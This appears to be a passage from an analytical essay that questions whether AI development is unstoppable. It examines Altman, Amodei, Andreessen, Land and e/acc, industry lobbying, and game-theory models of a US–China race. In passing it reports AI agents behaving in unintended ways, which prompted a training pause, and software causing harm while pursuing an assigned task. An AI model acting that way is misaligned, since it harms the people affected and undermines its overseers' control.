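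Altman mentions past spending but leaves it out of his forecast that "AI is going to get better with scale". A few paragraphs later he asks for investment, warning that if people don't build enough infrastructure, AI will be a scarce resource that "wars get fought over". He therefore predicts the results of investment as if it were settled, even though his request treats it as optional.

Altman's choice of units also affects how near the future sounds. He wrote that superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand days (!)", and Fortune repeated the phrase in the headline of Morris (2024), *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*. Three thousand days is a little over eight years. Altman left the date open, adding that it might take longer, "but I'm confident we'll get there".

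Altman says in his essay that technology took humanity from the Stone Age to the Agricultural Age and then the Industrial Age, and that the Intelligence Age comes next. Barkett observes that this makes AGI the next in a series, and that the word "path" suggests a destination that exists whether or not anyone chooses to go there.

However, people name historical ages in retrospect and pick the ones that lead to their own present. Commentators in the mid-twentieth century announced an Atomic Age and a Space Age, and neither is on Altman's list. *The Intelligence Age* (Stevens, 2024), a critique with the same title as Altman's essay, proposes calling the present the "age of inflation", arguing that the AI industry is inflating its use of resources, its valuations and its promises. Kurzweil's series is much longer, running from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang through life, brains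 and technology to the Singularity, but he too chose the milestones knowing where he wanted the series to end.

Altman's comparison with farming and industrialisation has some merit. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, which is decent evidence that it did not depend on one group's decision. Industrialisation supports him less, because it began in one country and others copied it, often as deliberate state policy. Both changes took generations and involved millions of people, so no small group could have stopped them. By contrast, a handful of well-known companies train the frontier AI models.

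### An ordinary signal to investors?

A close reading of two essays leaves out the audience and depends on the reader. Another reader might classify some passages differently, such as those where Amodei hedges. The essays may also resemble each other partly because of a shared background, since Amodei was vice president of research at OpenAI before he founded Anthropic with other former OpenAI staff. Barkett accepts that imitation and common market pressures may explain some of the resemblance.

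*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of a wider group of AI executives, found a broad range of positions. Some executives presented technology as the main or inevitable driver of progress, while others were optimistic about AI but explicitly valued non-technological efforts. Their positions also changed over time. Barkett limits his claim to safety-minded frontier companies that address policymakers, so these results don't refute it, but they make his finding hard to extend to the whole industry. The study also gives reason to be suspicious of the moderates, as Barkett does, because their talk of responsible innovation might help to keep the industry in charge of its own oversight.

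Barkett grants that such essays also work as ordinary signals to investors and regulators. When "The Intelligence Age" came out, the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge read it partly as a message to interested investors about Altman's business. Barkett objects only that the signaling explanation takes the companies' interests as given, when the essays help create the role those interests come from, that of a steward of humanity's technological future.

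He thinks the difference matters for policy. If the essays were only public relations, disclosure rules might be enough. But if they help create the companies' authority, he would want public forums where the companies have to appear as businesses and defend their interests against other people's.

Both explanations predict much the same essays, so reading the essays more closely won't show which is right. Two firms that need money and goodwill from the same people will probably tell similar stories, and Barkett concedes that in a new field this can be rational for everyone. He replies that the essays share a structure as well as a style, but firms with the same audiences could well converge on structure too. A better test is whether a leader's language changes when his circumstances do. In November 2026 Altman proposed that every lab should be willing never to build superintelligence if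 the alternative is losing control, which suggests that he could depart from the picture he had drawn in 2024. That is some evidence against Barkett's description of the picture as a "compulsion".

### What the common comparisons leave out

**Physical thresholds.** Words such as "singularity", "event horizon" and "takeoff" liken AI to a natural process and leave out the people running it. "Singularity" comes from mathematics and physics, and Fisher and Severini report that writers have since produced at least nine overlapping theories of it. In some of the older theories, the event horizon is the point beyond which nobody can predict what happens. Altman's 2025 remark treats it as a point of no return, which is a much stronger idea.

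Comparing AI progress to a black hole is reasonable in one respect, since a process that feeds on its own results can speed up. But AI development, unlike a black hole, needs funding. Amodei rejects the idea of an instant Singularity because hardware and experiments take time, and says that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". "Takeoff" is a more useful image than "event horizon", because a pilot can abandon a takeoff until the plane reaches a certain speed. OpenAI was still able to pause training of its most capable models in September 2026, fifteen months after Altman announced that the takeoff had started.

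People who say that the genie is out of the bottle or that Pandora's box is open overlook the difference between AI that already exists and AI that nobody has built yet. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) records that William Dally of Nvidia used the genie metaphor in a Senate hearing, arguing that AI algorithms are widely published and that anyone can send software around the world. He is right about published software, because no government can be sure of deleting every copy of a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. But we can infer very little from this about models that do not exist yet, which developers can train only with large numbers of chips.

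The genie story is also less discouraging than people remember. In the *Thousand and One Nights*, the fisherman who lets the genie out tricks him back into his jar. Listeners may understand the metaphor differently than the speaker intended. In *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the public's metaphors for AI, one participant compared AI to the genie in *Aladdin*, which "does what it is told no matter the consequences". That participant was worried about obedience, a problem people can still do something about.

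**General-purpose inventions.** Comparisons with fire, electricity and printing suggest that something so useful is bound to spread. AI does resemble these inventions in having many uses. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists fire among the common analogies, and contrasts nuclear weapons, a narrow class of military technology, with AI, which has uses across the whole economy. Many people want a technology with many uses, which would make a complete ban harder to agree on and enforce.

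Comparisons of AI to fire or the printing press leave out who owns the technology, when it arrives and on what terms. Fire, for example, had no owner who could set terms for its use. Printing in Arabic script did not begin in Istanbul until the 1720s, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg, even though the city was rich and literate. Arguments based on a list of successful inventions also leave out the inventions that failed.

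Amodei's essay notes that individuals usually end up adopting health and consumer technologies, and cites the spread of mobile phones in sub-Saharan Africa through markets alone. The technologies that do get held back, such as nuclear power, tend to depend on collective political decisions. He regrets this, but it is evidence against inevitability. By his rule, chatbots are like mobile phones, but the data centres that train frontier models may be more like power stations.

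The Manhattan Project is an odd precedent to cite for an unstoppable technology, because a government ordered and paid for it. It shows how quickly a state can build something when it believes an enemy is doing the same. It also shows that a project can continue after that belief is gone. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944, after he learned that Germany had given up on a bomb, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

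A gold rush is a better comparison for AI investment, since thousands of people join in and one miner who stays at home makes no difference. But it leaves out the power of courts to stop some kinds of mining. In 1884 a federal judge in California forbade mining companies to dump debris into the rivers because it was burying farms downstream. The ruling effectively ended large-scale hydraulic mining, even though plenty of gold remained in the hills.

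The metaphor of a vehicle that people can steer but not stop is less fatalistic than the others. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei wrote that the progress of AI technology is "inexorable, driven by forces too powerful to stop", but that people can change the order in which companies build things, the uses they choose and how they introduce AI to society. "We can't stop the bus," he concluded, "but we can steer it." Steering matters to his argument because he wants research on how AI models work inside to mature before the models become extremely powerful.

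The bus metaphor leaves out Anthropic's own part in speeding up AI development by building frontier models. Later in the same essay, Amodei also describes a way to slow down. If export controls on chips gave democracies a lead of one or two years over China, he writes, they might "spend" part of it on putting the research on a firmer footing before going on to truly powerful AI. If the United States and China reached that point together, he thinks any slowdown would be "essentially impossible". His claim that the bus can't be stopped therefore depends on his judgement about competition with China.

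## What do Marc Andreessen and accelerationist investors claim?

Marc Andreessen wants AI development to go faster, while Amodei wants to steer it. Andreessen explained why in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which he posted on the website of his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz. Much of it consists of single sentences beginning "We believe". Instead of giving citations, Andreessen lists 56 "patron saints" and promises that anyone who reads them will become a techno-optimist. One of them, John Galt, is a character in a novel. The three most relevant to his claims about acceleration are Ray Kurzweil, the philosopher Nick Land, and a Twitter account called @BasedBeffJezos.

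### The manifesto's argument

Andreessen believes that "everything good is downstream of growth" and that a society which stops growing turns to fighting over what it has, then collapses. He argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that only technology can sustain it forever because rich countries' populations are shrinking and resource use has limits.

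Most economists would accept the core of this, since productivity accounts for most of the long-run rise in living standards. But the conclusion is about technology as a whole, so it doesn't show whether a particular technology will add to growth, or whether it would add more if companies built it two years sooner.

Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, Andreessen says that prices gather information no central planner could collect, and he calls the market "a form of intelligence". He says that markets and technology form a loop. Trade and competition push prices down, buyers have money left over, and entrepreneurs invent new products for them to spend it on, which starts the next round. He calls this loop the "techno-capital machine" and says that it "never ends, but instead spirals continuously upward".

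Andreessen's evidence is that the spiral has been running for hundreds of years. But his manifesto opens with a passage in which the writer Marian Tupy says that humans have existed for 300,000 years and that living standards took off only in the 18th century. The spiral has therefore run for less than a tenth of one per cent of human history. People traded and invented for thousands of years before it began, so markets and technology were not enough to start it. Historians still argue about what else it needed, and whatever that was could presumably disappear.

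Andreessen cites Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, under which technological advances "tend to feed on themselves", to explain why the spiral should speed up. In 2020, however, the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues calculated that doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at a steady rate only because companies kept hiring more researchers.

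Andreessen defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development" and wants it to "ensure the fulfillment" of Kurzweil's law. AI matters so much to him because he thinks intelligence and energy drive the spiral. He calls AI a "universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. He therefore claims that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented, had its development not been stopped, "a form of murder".

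This last step is the weakest, because delay can also save lives. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide until its distributor supplied better safety data. The delay spared the United States most of the birth defects that the drug caused elsewhere.

The same reasoning applies to AI, with larger numbers. Suppose a finished system would save a million lives a year, so a one-year delay would mean a million more deaths. If a year of extra safety work cut the chance of a disaster that kills all eight billion people by more than one in 8,000, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average. To reject this conclusion, Andreessen would have to argue that the chance of such a disaster is practically zero or that a delay would not reduce it.

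He had tried the first of these in *Why AI Will Save the World*, a June 2023 essay where he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error because software doesn't want anything. That argument addresses the fear of machines with motives, but not cases like the Hugging Face attack, in which software did serious harm while pursuing a task that people had given it. In the manifesto he doesn't weigh the risk, and mentions "existential risk" only as one of the names for a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology.

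### Nick Land and capital that drives itself

Andreessen credits the idea of the techno-capital machine to Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. According to *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), a New Yorker article republished by Kritik Bakis, Land described capitalism in 1993 as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence assembling itself out of human beings. In a 1994 talk called "Meltdown", he said that a "technocapital singularity" had captured the Earth and that markets were learning to manufacture intelligence.

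The idea that capital "drives itself" has a sober version. Firms that put their profits into better machines outgrow firms that don't, and the survivors then have more profit to put into machines. No one has to intend the overall result, just as evolution produces eyes without a designer, and a manager who dislikes it can only leave and make room for a competitor. But the law affects which firms survive. If it fines polluters heavily enough, the same competition makes clean factories outgrow dirty ones.

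Land and Andreessen differ most over where the process leads. Andreessen calls the machine perhaps "the most pro-human thing there is" and says, "It serves us." Land wrote in "Meltdown" that "nothing human makes it out of the near future", and he had not softened much by October 2025. He told Sobchak that month (*In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*) that "the acceleration isn't progress" and that optimism and pessimism are "emotional categories that don't apply here". He said people can't command the process but can move with it, and that the only agency they have left is "alignment". By this he means people cooperating with the process, the reverse of what AI researchers mean by the word.

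Andreessen adopts Land's account of what drives change but predicts a different outcome, so he needs a reason to expect it. His reason is that firms prosper by selling people what they want, and he points out that in 2019 the world had more jobs, at higher wages, than ever before. But firms still needed people as workers and customers then, and Land expects a time when they won't. If machines did most of the work and owned or controlled most of the money, firms would no longer need to sell to humans to grow, and the 2019 record would be a poor guide to what came next. Someone who thinks AI will always need human partners can side with Andreessen, but the history of markets cannot settle whether that forecast is right.

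### Effective accelerationism and the appeal to physics

@BasedBeffJezos turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist whom the podcast Bankless introduced as the founder of the AI start-up Extropic. He helped to launch effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which he wrote as Beff Jezos, begins with the physicist Jeremy England's theory of "dissipative adaptation", which holds that matter receiving energy from outside tends to rearrange itself to absorb and disperse more of it. Verdon treats life, evolution and intelligence as cases of this tendency. He describes companies and states as larger organisms competing for resources. In his view, capitalism moves resources to whichever of them uses them best and is "a form of intelligence", an idea he credits to Land.

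Verdon concludes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy, and that e/acc should follow the "will of the universe". He says regulators will fail because their models are too simple for a chaotic system and because top-down control suppresses the variety that lets a civilisation adapt.

He derives the exponential from the Jarzynski–Crooks theorem, which is sound physics but has a narrower meaning. In a simplified form it states that

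P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(ΔS/k)

where ΔS is the total entropy (roughly, disorder) that a process produces and k is Boltzmann's constant. A process that produces 10k of entropy is about 22,000 times as likely to run forwards as backwards. The theorem therefore tells us how hard it is to undo a process. It does not tell us that the process is likelier than a different one that produces less entropy. England's own work does compare different outcomes, but his formula includes a term for how easily a system can reach each of them, and the outcome that disperses the most energy may be very hard to reach. Nobody has worked out these terms for an economy.

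Accelerationists also care about speed, and thermodynamics doesn't determine speed. Diamond is less stable than graphite at room temperature and pressure, but it changes into graphite so slowly that diamonds last. Even if physics did favour a universe full of machine intelligence, we couldn't infer from that whether it would take ten years or ten million, and the dispute over AI policy is about that sort of difference.

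Even if Verdon's physics were right, a trend in nature is not a reason to help it along. A reader commenting under his notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her body's nutrients return to the soil. Verdon could respectably say that he values intelligence and growth for their own sake, but then his argument would rest on those values rather than on thermodynamics. His appeal to the "will of the universe" also makes him the clearest target for the charge in Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* that the movement puts a technological imperative "framed as inevitable" above human dignity. Parts of the movement, Verdon included, would welcome non-biological successors to humanity.

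### If nothing can stop it, why push?

Andreessen devotes a long passage to "The Enemy", whose ideas include sustainability, tech ethics, risk management and the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back a risky technology until they have evidence that it is safe. But if the techno-capital spiral never ends, it seems to need no deliberate push, and its opponents are at worst a nuisance. He also insists that people "will always be the masters of technology", and he closes with a quotation from the physicist David Deutsch, who says that the future is "open, not predetermined".

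Verdon's notes contain the same tension. He writes that e/acc should acknowledge the process and help accelerate it, and he warns that too much regulation "slows down progress". According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, effective accelerationists worry that public fears about the industry could "extinguish the light of tech itself". That worry is hard to reconcile with their belief that the universe favors their cause.

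Andreessen's best reply is that he is describing a tendency. On this view, people want better tools and markets reward whoever supplies them, so the technology will come eventually, but bad policy can delay it for decades and cause preventable deaths. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, a hostile account, describes his machine similarly, as a force destined to bring about an upward spiral "if not constrained".

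Karl Marx answered the same objection in much the same way. In the preface to *Capital* he wrote that a society can neither leap over the stages of its development nor abolish them by law, but can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs". Although Andreessen blames communism for many of his enemies' ideas, his own argument may derive from Marx's through Land, who developed his theory in a Warwick research group whose members, Sobchak notes, were ostensibly Marxists.

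The reply makes most of the manifesto consistent. If powerful AI is certain to arrive but its date isn't fixed, then pushing development forward has a purpose, and the line about murder makes sense as a claim about the harm of waiting. But Andreessen can then no longer suggest that regulation is futile, and his own favourite example shows how large a concession that is.

That example is nuclear power. Andreessen recounts that in 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, and that the country did not build them. It had about 100 reactors in 2000. He blames the precautionary principle, and calls the failure "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". He adds that Americans can build the plants now, "anytime we decide we want to". By his own account, a rich market economy turned away from an immensely useful technology for half a century because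 people decided against it. If policy could hold back superintelligence for that long, governments would have far more control over it than advocates of pacing ask for.

France did build its reactors. Its government adopted a crash programme in 1974, a state-owned utility carried it out, and nuclear plants were soon generating most of the country's electricity. Andreessen says central planning is "doomed to fail", but in this case the country that relied on it accelerated while the more market-minded country did not.

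A defender could argue that AI will be harder to hold back than reactors, because software is easier to copy than a power station and no other technology can replace AI as coal and gas replaced uranium. These are fair points, but they aren't part of Andreessen's argument about techno-capital. He would have to make a separate case about rivals and substitutes.

The claimed tendency also has no deadline, so Andreessen could cite superintelligence in 2030 as proof of it, or blame the enemies for a delay if it hasn't arrived by 2080. He would need to say how long a delay would count against him. At times he seems not to believe in the tendency himself, as when he warns that a society without growth ends in "ultimately death", which implies that the process can die and needs protection.

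Land instead treats opposition to acceleration as an inevitable part of the process, and one that always comes too late. His *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) begins by warning readers that they will probably be too slow to deal with the subject coherently. In a passage quoted in Patheos' *Christianity and Christchurch* (2019), he writes that humans will "completely inevitably" define acceleration as a problem and call for action, and that accelerationism can only reply, "You're finally saying that now?"

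Stated this way, the claim is about speed, and evidence can count against it. OpenAI paused training of its latest model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little more than two weeks after its agents had behaved in unintended ways, then released it to a limited set of users, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* At least one institution was quick enough to act. Land himself has also described a brake on industrial capitalism, a political left that grows up alongside it, drains its momentum and calls the result progress. He resents this brake but doesn't deny its effect.

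Andreessen says that techno-optimism is "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy". Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, rejected this claim the day after the manifesto came out. A charitable reading of the manifesto supports Meyer, because if policy stands between people and abundance, as Andreessen believes, abundance depends largely on who makes that policy.

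### What Andreessen Horowitz has to gain

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invests outside investors' money in private companies and profits when its stakes rise in value. It has invested in dozens of AI companies, according to Mother Jones. They include OpenAI, Musk's xAI and the French developer Mistral, whose funding round the firm led two months after Andreessen published the manifesto. Rules that slowed AI development would probably reduce the value of many of these stakes.

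The firm also has to persuade investors to give it money. In August 2026, George and Raghuram (2026) announced in *Expanding the a16z Growth Fund and Platform* that its fifth growth fund, for companies that are already expanding, had reached $8.5 billion. They listed at least six "mega-trends" and wrote that there is "no upper bound on the demand to turn compute into business outcomes". If the firm charged a 2% annual fee, which is conventional in venture capital, it would collect $170 million a year from a fund of that size before any company in it succeeded.

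George and Raghuram are sure about the trends but much less sure about which companies will succeed. They write that founders are the key to building great businesses and that the firm's job is to identify them. This combination of views suits people who manage other people's money, because certain demand for AI gives investors a reason to put money into the sector, and the difficulty of spotting winners gives them a reason to pay an expert to choose.

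The legal notice beneath the manifesto is more cautious than the text. It contains warnings that projections may change without notice and that investors in the firm's funds may lose everything. Such notices appear on most financial websites, so this one doesn't show that the firm doubts its own claims. Still, it is a useful reminder that technology could keep improving indefinitely while most of the companies selling it failed.

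Andreessen anticipates the complaint about self-interest. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators capture only about 2% of the value their technology creates, and infers that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic". Verdon went further, calling donations to charity a waste compared with investing in start-ups, in remarks quoted by Mother Jones. But Nordhaus estimated an average over past innovations, most of which rivals could eventually copy. A company that kept superintelligence to itself might capture much more, and even 2% of an enormous sum is a strong financial reason to want the technology soon.

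The firm's policy agenda fits uneasily with the endless spiral. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) wrote, "Bad government policies are now the #1 threat to Little Tech," their name for start-ups. A threat that large must be able to do lasting damage. The firm also helps to fund a super PAC, a political spending group, and lobbies against state AI laws. Andreessen has personal reasons to care about policy too. According to a New York Times report summarised in the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, President Biden's proposed minimum income tax on billionaires led Andreessen to switch his support to Donald Trump. All this suggests that Andreessen and his partners, when they spend their own money, act as though governments can make a very large difference, though it doesn't make the growth argument wrong.

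### What the investors said in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 Andreessen called R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, "AI's Sputnik moment". The United States responded to Sputnik by creating a federal space agency and spending a great deal of public money, so the comparison suits a state programme better than a free market. By that October Sobchak was describing him as an official adviser to the White House. His firm has not disowned the manifesto. On 1 January 2026 it reposted the October 2023 podcast episode *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, though a holiday repost is weak evidence of current opinions.

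George and Raghuram announced the larger fund under the slogan "It's time to grow" twelve days before Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier". The investor David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI and crypto czar until March 2026, replied to that call. "Go ahead," he told Amodei and Altman in a post that CzechCrunch's *Je reálné zpomalení AI?* reproduces. "You guys are the frontier." He said that by any reasonable measure their two companies had a duopoly. He added that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", as Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reports. His objection was to special regulatory treatment for the two companies.

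Whatever Sacks intended, he contradicted the claim that no one can control AI development by naming two firms that could agree to hold back. Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the 2008 housing crash, also suspected the labs' motives, but for nearly the opposite reason. He thought that "competition is coming up fast" and that a slowdown would protect the incumbents from it.

If Sacks is right about the duopoly, a pause by two companies would slow frontier AI development considerably. On Burry's view, the slowdown would last only until the others caught up, which would take roughly six months if the two companies had a six-month lead. Both men think the outcome depends on who is ahead and by how much, which can be measured and has little to do with thermodynamics or the direction of history.

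## Does competition with China make AI development unstoppable?

According to the race argument, one side cannot slow down because a rival would go on and win. In American debates about AI the rival is nearly always China. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. China will keep developing AI whatever the United States does.
2. The first country to build the most powerful AI gains a decisive advantage over the other.
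3. Neither country could check that the other was keeping an agreement to slow down.
4. An American slowdown would therefore be futile, since the technology would arrive anyway, and dangerous, since China would control it.

The argument that the United States should not restrict AI because China would benefit assumes that Americans have a choice. A lobbyist who uses it to oppose an AI law must think that Congress could pass the law and that it would slow companies down. At most, the argument could show that no country can prevent the development of powerful AI by acting alone.

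Each country can also make the argument about the other. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building AGI, points out that the "they" who would "rush ahead" means China to Americans, the United States to the Chinese, and both to Europeans and Indians. If Washington races because it expects Beijing to race, and Beijing does the same, both expectations come true, and neither government learns what the other would have done if it had a way out of the race. Merton's bank run works in much the same way, with expectations that bring about what they predict.

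### What companies have asked for

In March 2025 AI companies and investors sent the White House proposals for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI asked for federal preemption of state AI laws, saying those laws risked "bogging down innovation" and "undermining America's leadership position". According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025), state legislatures had more than 781 AI bills pending, and preemption could have blocked them all. OpenAI also asked for legal protection to train models on copyrighted material, and warned that without it the AI race was effectively over.

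In its public summary, OpenAI said people's freedom to use AI needed protection both from "autocratic powers" and from "layers of laws and bureaucracy". This pairing presents state legislators who want safety tests as a lesser version of the same threat as the Chinese government. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, thought the United States was winning on talent and chips but that China's authoritarian system had let it advance quickly on energy, according to FOX Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*. Electricity was also one of OpenAI's main costs.

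Andreessen Horowitz similarly asked for the federal government, not the states, to set the rules for developing models, and for the law to punish harmful uses of AI rather than restrict development.

At the Senate in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman how harmful a European-style system of prior approval would be to winning the AI race, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". Two years earlier, he had told senators that a new agency should license the most capable models. DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 had since changed the evidence about China, but OpenAI had also become a much bigger business with more to lose from a delay.

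In May 2025 the House voted to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate struck out the ban by 99 votes to 1 in July. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Leading the Future, a super PAC backed mainly by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law, the RAISE Act. The super PAC's leaders said that such laws would help China win. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation.

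Bores's law requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Whether it could make the United States lose the race depends on how long compliance takes and how long the American lead is. A company could presumably write a safety plan in much less time than a Chinese rival would need to catch up. The industry has a better argument that fifty different state laws would take longer to satisfy than one, but that is a reason to want a single federal law and has little to do with China.

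Nvidia has instead used the same rivalry to argue against American export controls. Jensen Huang, who resigned as its chief executive in November 2026, had argued that the controls were a failure. He believed Chinese firms would build AI anyway, and that if they couldn't buy American chips they would develop their own and eventually compete with Nvidia around the world. In 2025 he estimated that the Chinese AI market would soon be worth about $50 billion. Trump made a similar point on 20 November 2026, though he wanted to sell only older chips. "If we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves," he said, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

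China is making its own AI chips even though it can buy some of Nvidia's. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get under licence, and they had ordered few because they were trying to build their own. This isn't a clean test of Huang's argument, because the H200 is a second-tier product and China might want Nvidia's best chips more. But it suggests that selling chips to China won't keep it dependent on them.

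Both companies started from the claim that China will keep developing AI regardless. OpenAI, which competes with Chinese labs, concluded that the government should regulate American labs less. Nvidia, which could sell to labs in both countries, concluded that the government should allow those sales. The claim does not determine which policy to adopt, so each company could draw the conclusion that suited its business.

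Trump has made a local version of the argument against communities that don't want data centres. "If it's not this country, there's somebody else outside," he said at the same briefing, then added that his government would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he can enforce that, the government has a good deal of control over where data centres go.

### Two countries and a choice

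An example with invented numbers shows when a race traps both sides. Suppose that the United States and China each value being first to superintelligence at 100 and being second at 0. Each can race or pause, and pausing means taking enough time to make the system safe, so one of them still builds it in the end. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, it is certain to be first. If the winner raced, there is a 20% chance that people lose control of the system, in which case neither country gets the 100 and both suffer the same loss.

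If losing control has a payoff of -50 for each country, a country that races alone has an expected payoff of 70 (80% of 100 minus 20% of 50). Each cell lists the American payoff first.

| Loss of control costs 50 | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US pauses | 50, 50 | −10, 70 |
| US races | 70, −10 | 30, 30 |

Racing is better for the United States whatever China does, because it gets 70 instead of 50 if China doesn't race, and 30 instead of −10 if China does. The same is true for China, so both race and get 30, although both would prefer the 50 they would get if neither raced. This is called a prisoner's dilemma, and it is what people usually have in mind when they say the race can't stop.

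Now suppose that losing control costs each country 200, twice what winning brings.

| Loss of control costs 200 | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US pauses | 50, 50 | −40, 40 |
| US races | 40, −40 | 0, 0 |

Racing against a country that pauses now has a payoff of 40, and pausing alongside it has a payoff of 50, so each side wants to pause if the other will, but neither wants to pause alone. Given the payoffs in the table, the United States does better on average by pausing only if it thinks China is at least 80% likely to pause. The game changes from one kind to the other when the penalty for losing control reaches 150, so disaster has to be more than slightly worse than winning is good.

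Monitoring could make an agreement work even in the first table, without being certain to catch every cheat. Suppose a country that cheats gets 70 if it goes undetected, but only 30 if inspectors catch it early enough for the other country to resume racing. If inspectors catch more than half of all cheats that early, cheating brings less on average than the 50 a country gets for keeping the agreement, so even a country that cares only about itself will keep it.

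Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) work out a fuller version in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. It comes mostly from KU Leuven in Belgium and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The institute's members therefore have a stake in the result, though anyone can check the algebra.

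The model has four variables. The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where it doesn't matter who wins, to 1, where the winner takes everything. C is the cost of losing control, measured against a safe win worth 1. The last, σ, is uncertainty about whether the technology will work. When both countries behave alike, the leader's chance of winning is

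P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

and each country's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]

where s is the country's own level of safety and s′ is its rival's. Pausing means a safety level of 1, and racing means 0.85, or a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. A country that races against an equal that has paused also improves its odds. With σ at 0.1, its chance of winning goes from 50% to about 82%.

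Roussel and colleagues find four possible outcomes. In "Preemption" both countries race. In "Trust" both prefer a joint pause, but each fears the other will cheat. In "Safe Harmony" both pause whatever the other does. In "Subversion" the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. For two equally matched countries, the formulas give an outcome that depends on C as follows.

| Assumptions | Both race | Both pause if they trust each other | Both pause regardless |
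|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |

People who are sure that superintelligence is coming and that the winner will take everything are therefore describing the conditions in which countries are most likely to race. In the second row, the cost at which both countries pause regardless falls from 8.9 to 2.2 when they become less sure that the technology will work. Confident forecasts of superintelligence raise that cost if governments believe them.

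A lead also changes the result. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries behaved alike, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. The leader then prefers to pause even against a racing rival once C passes about 1.4, but the laggard keeps racing until C passes about 3.6. Aditya Sinha, a public policy writer, argues in The New Indian Express that Amodei's plan to pace AI development assumes this situation, and that a laggard stops when it fears catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. The formulas support his claim about the laggard's motives. But having fewer chips also makes the laggard less likely to win. Its chance of overtaking a leader that pauses is about 38% in this example, and would be about 3% if the gap were two and a half times as wide. Chip controls could therefore make the laggard's racing much less dangerous without persuading it to stop.

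The model's biggest weakness is its definition of a moratorium, under which one of the two countries still wins safely and collects the full prize. A lasting ban would mean giving up the prize. If such a ban were worth nothing to either country, each would keep to it only when C was above about 5.7, rather than 1.6. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, such as limiting the game to two players and a single move, and treating each state as one rational actor. They expect extra players to make pausing harder. They also infer that governments increasingly fear losing control, but their evidence is mostly open letters, Western policy and polls of Americans, and the model also depends on the Chinese government's views.

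### Would China continue regardless?

The Chinese government could stop its own companies. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the share listing of Ant Group, an affiliate of the technology company Alibaba, two days before trading was due to start. It is unclear whether the government wants to stop them. Roussel and colleagues report that a commentator at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, cites Alibaba's plan to spend more than $53 billion on a path to superintelligence as a reason not to pause. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Dung also worked on the Leuven model, so the two papers are not independent.

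China's reaction to Amodei's proposal in September 2026 was hostile. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, quotes the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". But Amodei wanted the United States to tighten chip controls while it slowed down, so China had an obvious reason to object. China might respond differently to an offer that bound both countries equally, but nobody has made one.

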